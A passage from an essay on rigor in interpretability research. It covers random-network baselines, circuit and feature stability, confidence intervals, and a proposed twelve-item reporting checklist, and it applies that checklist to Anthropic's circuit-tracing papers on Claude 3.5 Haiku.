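The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, comparing the trained model with 100 random versions each time. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, a small open language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers gave significantly better results than the random networks.

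In the third experiment, on Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers increased it slightly, so the trained model's final layers predicted location clearly better than the random ones.

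BERT may still track whether a review is positive, despite these results. Words like "awful" reveal the answer, and a probe may still detect them after the text has passed through random layers. Comparing a probe's score with guessing therefore counts information that was already in the text, while comparing it with the score on a random network shows what training added. If a scam probe scores 92% on the company's assistant and 90% on a random network, the 92% is very little evidence of what the assistant has learned.

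Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. They sampled 100 features per autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the marked-words test that Chen examined.

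In many settings, features from the trained and randomised models scored about the same, especially for the larger models. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to roughly chance.

In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words than features from randomised models, which mostly responded to one or a few. This suggests that the trained models had more abstract features, although variety of words is an indirect measure of abstraction. The usual description score did not reflect this difference, so a company that reports a high score should also report the score for a randomised model.

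Controls for probes, such as shuffling the labels, take very little compute. The random-network test takes more for autoencoders, because researchers have to train a new autoencoder on each random network. Training twenty might be too much for a large commercial model, but even one would give readers a baseline.

### How results change between runs

A method that passes the random-network test may still give a different answer each time researchers use it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a family of methods that estimate how much each connection in a network matters and keep the most important ones as the circuit. They made 100 new datasets by randomly resampling the original prompts, reran the search on each, and measured how much the circuits overlapped:

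J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

J, the overlap between circuits, averaged 0.56 across three small open models and three simple language tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. J was about 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

Changing the method's settings could make a much larger difference. In one task, a model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. For a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters, two settings of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. A paper that presented only one circuit would make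 the finding look far more certain than it is.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if J averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Most of their results come from fast approximations, which add noise. But when they calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2, a typical connection's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average size.

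Researchers may also make their estimates unstable by choosing when to stop an experiment. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that they can watch the results of an intervention experiment as they come in, or redirect it towards suspected failures, and that they usually then report a single estimate. Readers would need to know the stopping rule to judge whether that estimate is reliable.

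More data won't always settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Researchers can discover the redundancy by setting A to 0 in the full network and seeing that the output doesn't change, which shows that A can't be the only route.

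Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every possible circuit in a tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Language models may be less ambiguous, but they are too large for anyone to check this way.

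The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no match in the smaller one. Lin and Liu cite the result as about a third.

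Adding the unmatched features to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing real information. One of the added features responded to the phrase "make sure". Some features in larger dictionaries, however, combine simpler ones rather than filling such gaps. Leask and colleagues broke down an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a company reports that its model has no feature for some dangerous concept, readers should ask how large the dictionary was and whether the company tried other sizes.

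Researchers disagree about how many features recur when they retrain a dictionary of the same size. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of features. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% were shared between random seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The type of autoencoder may explain some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type, which penalises activity, was more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. The models and dictionary sizes also differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a closed model.

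Unstable features may matter less than these numbers suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A company that bases a safety claim on feature 41,207 could retrain the dictionary a few times and report how often a similar feature reappears.

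### Grading the evidence and rerunning the code

Even when a paper reports all these checks, readers still have to decide how much the evidence supports. In Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, an online guide to grading claims about circuits, each tier adds requirements to the one before:

| Tier | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
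| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it affects other behaviours much less |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated (within scope) | The account is complete within stated limits and has correctly predicted a new numerical result |

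In the email example, removing "scam" worked on 35 emails and removing a random feature worked on 6, so the claim would probably count as causally suggestive. The guide puts most published circuits in this tier. The weakest type of evidence determines the tier, so a dramatic intervention can't compensate for an unreliable measurement. The guide has separate verdicts for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims with equally good rivals. It rejects numerical scores because they imply more precision than the evidence supports.

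Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running the code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. The checker found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, it got a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, and traced the difference to an evaluation that had covered only some of the examples.

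The checker agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't see or run the code. These figures are rough because the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project. They still suggest that a checker with only the text will judge reproducibility badly. A reporting checklist is less affected, since it is only used to check whether the text contains certain facts, but it would not have caught the missing examples unless the authors had disclosed them.

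### What a company could do without releasing the weights

None of these proposals is mainly about closed models, and some assume that researchers have full access to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such access as an advantage interpretability has over other sciences.

| Proposal | Who can carry it out for a closed model |
|---|---|
| Stating assumptions (Lin and Liu) | The company's authors, in the text, with tests where needed |
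| Community review (Lan and colleagues) | Outsiders can criticise the paper but can't replicate the experiments |
| Random-network control | The company, which can publish the scores for both networks |
| Stability across prompts, settings and retrained tools | The company, which can publish the overlap |
| Evidence tiers (Mechanistic Validity) | Any reader, if the paper reports the controls |
| Running the code (Bai and colleagues) | The company, or an auditor with access to the model |

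Bugaud proposes testing predictions on models that the researchers haven't yet examined. This would also suit a large developer, which usually has several generations of its own models to test them on.

Most of these results would reveal little about the model. For example, nobody could reconstruct the weights from a probe's accuracy on the real network and on a random one, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to omit those two figures.

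## A twelve-item checklist for closed-model interpretability papers

No existing standard covers everything readers need to know about an interpretability experiment on a closed model. CONSORT has the best rules for counting cases but nothing on sparse autoencoders, and the rules that interpretability researchers have proposed often assume that outsiders can inspect the model's internals. The checklist below combines the parts of these rules that apply to closed models. It is one author's original proposal. No conference or company has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it improves papers.

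| Item | What the authors must state | Adapted mainly from | Possible without revealing secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | The model, its version, and the layers or components they studied | Model cards, STREAM | Mostly; a rough depth can replace the layer number |
| 2. Claim and assumptions | Whether they claim existence, frequency or cause, and what must hold for the claim to follow | Lin and Liu | Yes |
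| 3. Case flow | How many prompts, features or behaviours they tried, dropped and showed, and how they chose the ones shown | CONSORT's flow diagram | Yes, since these are only counts |
| 4. Timing | Which hypotheses, labels and measures they fixed before seeing the results | Preregistration | Yes, with a hash of the plan |
| 5. Success rate | Successes over attempts, the criterion for success, and a 95% interval | CONSORT | Yes |
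| 6. Tool fidelity | How closely the tool reproduces the model, and on what data | Research on sparse autoencoders | Yes, as percentages |
| 7. Intervention effect | Size, strength setting, number of trials and side effects, all on the original model | CONSORT's items on treatments and harms | Yes, with the strength in relative terms |
| 8. Baselines and nulls | Results of simpler methods and of controls such as random directions or randomised weights | Random-network tests | Yes |
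| 9. Variability | How the results change with the random seed, a retrained tool or reworded prompts | The NeurIPS form, stability studies | Yes |
| 10. Label reliability | Who or what named the features, whether they knew the outcome, and how accurate the names are | CONSORT's item on blinding, research on neuron labels | Usually |
| 11. Materials | What they have released, and the reason for withholding anything else | The NeurIPS form, CONSORT's item on data sharing | Yes, because a reason is enough |
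| 12. Interests and outside checks | The authors' financial interest, and whether anyone outside the company tested the result | CONSORT, STREAM | Yes |

### Models, claims and cases

Item 1 keeps readers from applying a finding to the wrong model. Companies update their products often, and a feature in one version may not exist in the next. A company that keeps its architecture secret can write "about two-thirds of the way through the network" instead of "layer 40".

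Item 2 separates claims that readers easily confuse. "The assistant has a feature that responds to scams" is a claim about existence, "the feature is active on 60% of scam emails" is about frequency, and "the feature triggers the warning" is about cause. Each needs different evidence. Lin and Liu list what researchers usually assume when they make claims about the features of a sparse autoencoder: that the features are the units the model itself uses, that they can't be split further, that each stands for one concept, and that the dictionary misses nothing relevant. A successful intervention shows that a feature matters, but it doesn't test whether the feature is one of the model's basic units. If removing a feature has no effect, the model may still represent the concept across many features. Authors can explain all this without revealing anything about the weights.

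For item 3, authors give the number of cases at every stage, including the features they tried before settling on one. Readers can then calculate how many hits to expect by chance:

expected false hits = m × α

Here m is the number of tests and α is the false-positive rate, the share of tests that would come out positive if there were no effect. The formula holds even when the tests overlap, as tests on the same emails always do. A team that screens 2,000 features at a rate of 1% should expect 20 hits even if none of the features affects the warning. If 26 features pass, most of them could easily be false hits. If a paper about one of those 26 doesn't report that 2,000 were tested, readers can't tell whether the team tested any others.

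Item 4 guards against presenting a discovery as a prediction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) is a good template. It studies how changing one feature in a small open model affects the features in the next layer. Before evaluating any method of predicting these effects, Li fixed the autoencoders, the text positions, the intervention strengths, the summary statistic and the criteria for success. Li marks every analysis added after the main results with a dagger. Readers have to take Li's word for the order of events, but a company that publishes a hash of its plan can prove that the plan existed by that date.

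### Success rates and their intervals

The statistic for item 5 is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, with a Wilson interval around it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of independent attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose one paper's intervention works on 50 of 200 prompts and another's works on 5 of 20. Both papers could report success on "a quarter" of prompts, but the intervals show that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 31% in the first case and from about 11% to 47% in the second.

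Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works well only with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that it gives an interval of zero width when every attempt succeeds, so 20 successes in 20 attempts would imply that the method never fails. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is also unreliable with small samples. In tests with only 15 cases, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

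No formula helps if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 200 prompts are ten copies each of 20 scam templates, with only the names and sums of money changed, and all ten copies of a template produce the same result. The experiment then has only 20 independent results, and the correct interval is 11% to 47%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, repeated its trials within each condition on the same prompt. When the analysis treated each group of related trials as one unit, the intervals for individual models became about four times as wide.

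### How well the tool reproduces the model

Researchers often study a tool's approximation of the model, so a finding may be about the tool. Item 6 requires two statistics for a sparse autoencoder or similar tool. The first is the share of activation variance that the tool leaves unexplained:

variance unexplained = Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation at the i-th word, x̂ᵢ is the tool's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. A perfect tool scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Li measured values between about 0.06 and 0.22 for public autoencoders on small Pythia models.

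The second statistic is the share of the model's performance that survives when the tool's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, define it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A tool that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.

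This percentage can make a tool look better than it is, because replacing activations with zeros usually damages the model very badly. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the tool recovers 95% of the loss. But with the usual natural logarithms, the rise of 0.4 from H to H* means that the probability the model gives to the correct next word typically falls by a third. Authors should therefore also report the rise, H* − H, which reveals little about the model to competitors.

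Readers need both statistics because a tool can improve on one and get worse on the other. In a related problem, Li's new method for predicting how features respond to an intervention cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. But on the one task Li tested, matching verbs to their subjects, it was worse at predicting the change in the model's output.

Authors must also say what text they used. A dictionary trained on web pages may reproduce web pages well and emails badly, so the figure for web pages would be of little use in judging a study of scam emails.

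### Interventions, controls and repeated runs

Some interpretability methods build a more readable copy of the model and intervene on that. This shows how the copy works, so item 7 covers only interventions on the original model. Authors need to give the strength of an intervention because results can depend heavily on it. In five pairs of autoencoders, Li found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, while reducing it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. A company can express the strength relative to the feature's usual value, which reveals nothing about the activations themselves.

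Item 7 also covers side effects. *SAEBench* tests whether researchers can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. An intervention that changes both answers is not specific enough to show what the feature represents.

Authors may find no side effects at all. If n independent trials show none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" comes from asking which failure rate q would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

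(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If no replies are garbled in 300 trials, the true rate is probably below about 1%, but with only 20 trials that upper bound rises to about 15%.

Item 8 shows whether a simpler or meaningless procedure would have done as well. Karvonen and colleagues report that baseline methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the paper's own tasks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. They trained probes to predict from neurons whether a text fitted a description, and scored the probes from 0 to 1. With one neuron, the probe scored 0.60 if the neuron had a matching description and 0.29 if it was picked at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A reader who saw only the 0.73 would overestimate how informative the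 descriptions were.

For item 9, authors repeat the work with something changed and report how much the result differs. Li trained autoencoders in eight runs, six from different random starts and two from the same start with the training data in different orders. The unexplained variance at the first of the two layers was almost identical in every run, between 0.1090 and 0.1094. But when Li transferred one run's map of how features influence one another to a different run, much of it was lost if each run kept only its own active features. A stable fidelity score therefore can't replace a test of whether the features are stable. Retraining a tool on a large commercial model may be expensive, but rewording the prompts takes little work.

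### Checking the names of features

A reader who sees the label "scam" will assume that the feature is active on scams and not on much else. Item 10 requires figures for both halves of that assumption:

precision = cases where the feature is active and the label is right / all cases where the feature is active

recall = cases where the feature is active and the label is right / all cases that fit the label

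Suppose the laboratory tests the "scam" feature on 500 emails, 200 of which are scams. The feature is active on 160 emails, 120 of which are scams. Its precision is 120/160 = 75%, and its recall is 120/200 = 60%.

Authors have to state these definitions because researchers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. They found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, as the formulas above do. Under that convention, the same results would be a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.64.

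Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test. In the example, the feature was active on 40 of the 300 genuine emails, or about 13%. At the same rates, in an inbox with 100 scams among 10,000 emails, it would be active on about 60 scams and 1,320 genuine emails, for a precision of about 4%. A company that wanted to use the feature as a scam detector would badly mislead readers if it quoted the 75% precision without saying that 40% of the test emails were scams.

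Both figures are proportions and need confidence intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 0.72 to 0.96 for a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 positive examples.

An automatic score for a description is not a good substitute. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron described as "year 2000 and 2001" that is active on "2000" but not on "2001". GPT-4's scoring method used ten excerpts from ordinary text for each neuron. Because "2001" is rare in ordinary text, the description would probably get a perfect score even though it is wrong about "2001".

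Whoever names the feature should not know what the intervention did. Otherwise a team could remove a feature called "urgent language", see the scam warning disappear, and rename the feature "scam" to fit the result. Teams can report all this without publishing the feature itself, though the label is occasionally sensitive, for example if it would help attackers find the feature that triggers a refusal.

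### Materials and interests

NeurIPS wants submitted code to be self-contained and executable, and authors who can't do this must explain why. Item 11 applies the same principle to prompts, data and tools. A company can keep its weights and feature dictionary private and still satisfy the item if it lists them and gives its reasons. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a company withheld its prompts for privacy or forgot to include them.

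For item 12, employees of the company should disclose any shares they own, and authors should say who outside the company tested the finding and with what access. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer. Without an answer, readers may assume that any outside commentators listed also checked the experiment.

### The checklist filled in

Suppose the laboratory behind the email assistant studies a newer version of it, using new emails and a new feature dictionary. In its paper, the laboratory claims that the "scam" feature is one cause of the warning. Every entry in this table is invented.

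| Item | What the paper reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | Version 2.1, as released to customers. The company withholds the layer as a trade secret | 0.5 |
| 2. Claim and assumptions | A causal claim, which assumes that removing the feature doesn't activate some unusual route through the network. The authors say what result would count against this | 1 |
| 3. Case flow | 2,000 features screened on practice emails at a false-positive rate of 1%; 26 passed; the authors chose the one with the largest effect. Of 260 new emails, 60 excluded for lack of a consistent warning and 200 tested. The paper prints two successes and two failures, drawn at random | 1 |
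| 4. Timing | Label, exclusion rule and success criterion fixed before the authors drew the new emails, with a published hash. A breakdown by type of scam came later | 1 |
| 5. Success rate | 50 of 200 emails (25%, interval 20% to 31%), each from a different template. Success means that at most 2 of 10 replies still contain a warning | 1 |
| 6. Tool fidelity | On emails, 18% of variance unexplained and 91% of loss recovered; on web pages, 12% and 95% | 1 |
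| 7. Intervention effect | With the feature at zero, the share of replies with a warning fell from 97% to 70% across the 200 emails. No garbled replies to 300 genuine emails, so the rate is probably below 1% | 1 |
| 8. Baselines and nulls | Removing a random feature of similar strength worked on 8 of 200 emails (4%, interval 2% to 8%). No simpler method and no randomised network | 0.5 |
| 9. Variability | Nothing | 0 |
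| 10. Label reliability | A language model named the feature from its 20 strongest examples, before any intervention. Precision 75% and recall 60% on 500 emails, 200 of them scams | 1 |
| 11. Materials | Emails, grading instructions and analysis code released. Weights and dictionary withheld because attackers could use them to suppress the warning | 1 |
| 12. Interests and outside checks | All the authors own shares in the company. Nobody outside it has tested the result | 1 |

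The paper scores 10 out of 12, but the individual entries are much more informative than the total. About 20 features would have passed the screening by chance, so passing is weak evidence that the "scam" feature matters. The test on new emails is much stronger evidence, because the feature had 50 successes, compared with 8 for a random feature. But readers can't tell whether the feature would reappear in a retrained dictionary.

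The entries also let readers recalculate the main result. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, and with a recall of 60% the feature was probably inactive on about 80 of the 200 emails. Excluding those emails would give 50 successes in 120, or about 42%. Both percentages are legitimate, as long as readers can see which emails each one covers.

Now suppose the laboratory had tested only 20 emails, with 5 successes for the "scam" feature and 1 for the random feature. The intervals would be 11% to 47% and 1% to 24%, which overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper would still get 10 points, because it would report the weak result as fully as the strong one.

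### How the marks work

An item scores 1 if the paper reports everything the item requires, 0.5 if it reports only part, and 0 if the assessor can't find the information in the main text, appendices, companion papers or released materials. Assessors have to check all of these because laboratories often describe a method in one paper and its results in another, and NeurIPS lets authors put supporting evidence in the supplement. A score of 0 is labelled "not found" rather than "not reported" because an assessor can miss a sentence in a long appendix, and anyone who finds it can correct the score.

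A company that withholds a fact but gives a reason earns 0.5, because readers at least know that the fact exists and why they can't see it. On item 11 a stated reason earns the full mark, since that item is about explaining what the company withholds. Giving credit for candour follows NeurIPS, which tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about the limitations of their work.

An item is "not applicable" only if the study contains nothing for it to describe. Such items are left out of the total. A study that uses only a simple probe, for example, has no reconstruction fidelity to report. But a paper that makes a causal claim without any intervention gets 0 on item 7, because readers need to know that the experiment is missing. Without this rule, authors could raise their percentage by skipping experiments.

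Which items a paper meets matters more than its total score because the items aren't interchangeable. Suppose two papers each score 10. One lacks items 11 and 12, so readers can judge the experiment but not the authors' interests or the reasons for withholding data. The other lacks items 3 and 5, so readers don't know how often the method failed or what the authors left out, and meeting every other item can't make up for that. Weighting the items would complicate the total without solving this problem. Small differences between totals are also unreliable, since two assessors may well disagree on several of the twelve marks.

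### Which papers get scored

The scored papers are publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that make claims about the internals of closed models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of the best known, investigates Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The papers were chosen for prominence, not at random, so their average mark is not an estimate for the whole field. The selection excludes short informal posts, such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, because it would be unfair to mark them as mature papers.

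This selection penalises openness. A laboratory that publishes ten detailed papers gives assessors ten chances to find gaps, while one that keeps its interpretability work private gets no low marks. The laboratory with the fewest zeros therefore isn't necessarily the most transparent. Several of the standards behind the checklist are also newer than some of the papers, so a low mark doesn't mean the authors broke a rule they knew about.

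### Does early research need a checklist?

A thoughtful case against a checklist comes from Anthropic. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely on standard measurements. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. In one of their team's projects, summary statistics for a new way of training dictionaries looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. Olah and Jermyn describe very careful measurement of a badly chosen quantity as a kind of cargo-cult science, which has only the appearance of rigor.

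They propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he didn't need error bars. His drawings would be convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

This is a good argument against demanding a number for everything, and against totals in particular, but a weaker one against items 2 and 3. If researchers claim only that a mechanism exists, one clear case may be enough, and reporting that it took 200 attempts to find doesn't weaken the claim. The number matters once readers assume the mechanism is typical. Also, anyone with a good microscope could look for Hooke's cells, but only the company can look inside a closed model.

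The signal of structure also depends on a control. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and warn that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produce striking pictures that mostly reflect the image, not the network. Text has structure too, which is why features from randomised networks can score so well. Running the method on a randomised network is one of the best ways to find out where the structure comes from.

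### Ticking boxes

Authors can complete a checklist without improving the paper, as some clinical trialists did with CONSORT. This checklist makes that harder because the assessor fills it in from the paper rather than relying on the authors' answers, and because most items require a number or a named choice. A paper gets credit for "the label was right in 120 of 160 cases" but not for "we carefully validated our labels", and readers can check whether the 160 matches the other counts in the paper. A company could still invent the number, but that would be a specific misstatement that an employee or auditor could expose.

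Authors can also meet an item with minimal effort. For item 8, they could compare a feature with a random direction too weak to have any effect and get the same mark as for a rigorous control. Only someone who knows the methods and reads the entry can catch this, which is another reason not to rely on the total.

### A complete report can still be false

A paper could get all 12 points and still be wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for item 6. If all activations lie along a single line running north to south, one autoencoder could describe a step north as the sum of a step mostly east and a step mostly west, each tilted slightly north, so that the east and west parts cancel. Another could do the same with steps that are mostly up and mostly down. Both would reconstruct every activation perfectly, although the directions they use have almost nothing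 in common. The proof shows that infinitely many autoencoders can do this. An author could therefore truthfully report perfect fidelity for features that have little to do with how the model works.

The example is artificially simple, but Karvonen and colleagues similarly point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could hold a separate feature for every possible activation. It could then reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them.

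Other items would catch some of these errors. Retraining the autoencoder (item 9) might show that the features change completely, and testing the labels (item 10) might show that they fit badly. But no set of disclosures will reliably expose a bug in the company's software or results that an author made up. Someone outside the company needs access to the model to do that, and readers can learn from item 12 whether anyone has had it.

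## Scoring Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it had released five months earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In the other paper, Lindsey and colleagues apply it to case studies that include rhyming, mental arithmetic and the refusal of dangerous requests. The papers get a single score because they share most of their authors and rely on each other for details.

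### How circuit tracing works

Haiku has attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each word. A single MLP neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of every MLP layer from a small number of features. Its dictionary holds 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on any one token. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

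ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and the weights W(k→ℓ) turn those strengths into contributions to layer ℓ. One feature can thus do work that the model spreads over many layers, which makes the resulting diagrams shorter. On one prompt, the average path from input to answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own tool. The drawback is that some steps the model really takes may disappear from the diagram.

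Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". To study a particular prompt, the researchers copy Haiku's attention patterns (which earlier words each word draws on) and add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. These steps guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

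Next, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly one feature pushes another. The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is its effect on the target per unit of activity, with attention held fixed. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can trace an answer backwards to the words of the prompt.

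Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the weak ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researcher finally intervenes on these groups in Haiku itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

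Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether it first identifies Texas or has memorised the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin", but a direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" group in Haiku, the "Texas" group weakened, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

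The swap is the best evidence in this case study, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce that particular city. The researchers also swapped in other places, and needed a stronger intervention when the place wasn't a US state.

These experiments support the claim that an internal "Texas" step influences the answer to this prompt. They don't show how often Haiku reasons in two steps, or how much the direct route contributes.

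### The marks

The marks below are one assessor's judgement, based on the text of the two papers. Some could be higher if a diagram contains a number that the text omits.

| Item | What the papers report, and what is missing | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The tool covers the MLP layers throughout the model and copies the attention patterns | 1 |
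| 2. Claim and assumptions | The case studies are "existence proofs" and may not generalise. Graphs are hypotheses about Haiku, since the replacement model may use different mechanisms | 1 |
| 3. Case flow | "Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts", and the highlighted cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample". Not found: the number of prompts | 0.5 |
| 4. Timing | The team chose labels and groups "prior to measuring perturbation results". It didn't formally preregister hypotheses, and it typically used the intervention layer with the largest effect | 1 |
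| 5. Success rate | In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word worked "in 70% of cases". Not found: an interval, or a rate for most other interventions | 0.5 |
| 6. Tool fidelity | A reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. Not found: how much of Haiku's performance survives the replacement, or the text used for the test | 0.5 |
| 7. Intervention effect | Changes in Haiku's own output, with many strengths given as multiples of a feature's activity. Few experiments have a number of trials, and the side effects cover mainly other features in the same graph | 0.5 |
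| 8. Baselines and nulls | Comparisons with simpler tools, raw neurons, unrelated paragraphs and other positions in a poem. Not found: interventions on random features in the case studies, or a randomised network | 0.5 |
| 9. Variability | Some results for other languages, reworded prompts and other dictionary sizes. Not found: a second dictionary trained from a different random start | 0.5 |
| 10. Label reliability | People named the features before the interventions, and admit "numerous mistakes" in arithmetic. Not found: an error rate for the labels in the case studies | 0.5 |
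| 11. Materials | Interactive graphs, the pruning procedure and the code for the interface. Not found: a reason for withholding Haiku's weights and the trained dictionary | 0.5 |
| 12. Interests and outside checks | The authors' affiliation with Anthropic and the names of people who reviewed a draft. Not found: shareholdings, or whether an outsider tested the results | 0.5 |

The total is 7.5 out of 12. A stricter assessor could take half a point off item 2, because the introduction says that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps, which is a claim about frequency. Item 4 could also lose half a point, since the papers don't say when the team decided what would count as a success in the poems. The gaps behind the nine half marks vary widely in how hard they are to close. Publishing the number of prompts would take one sentence, but training a second dictionary of 30 million features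 would be expensive.

### A quarter of an unknown number

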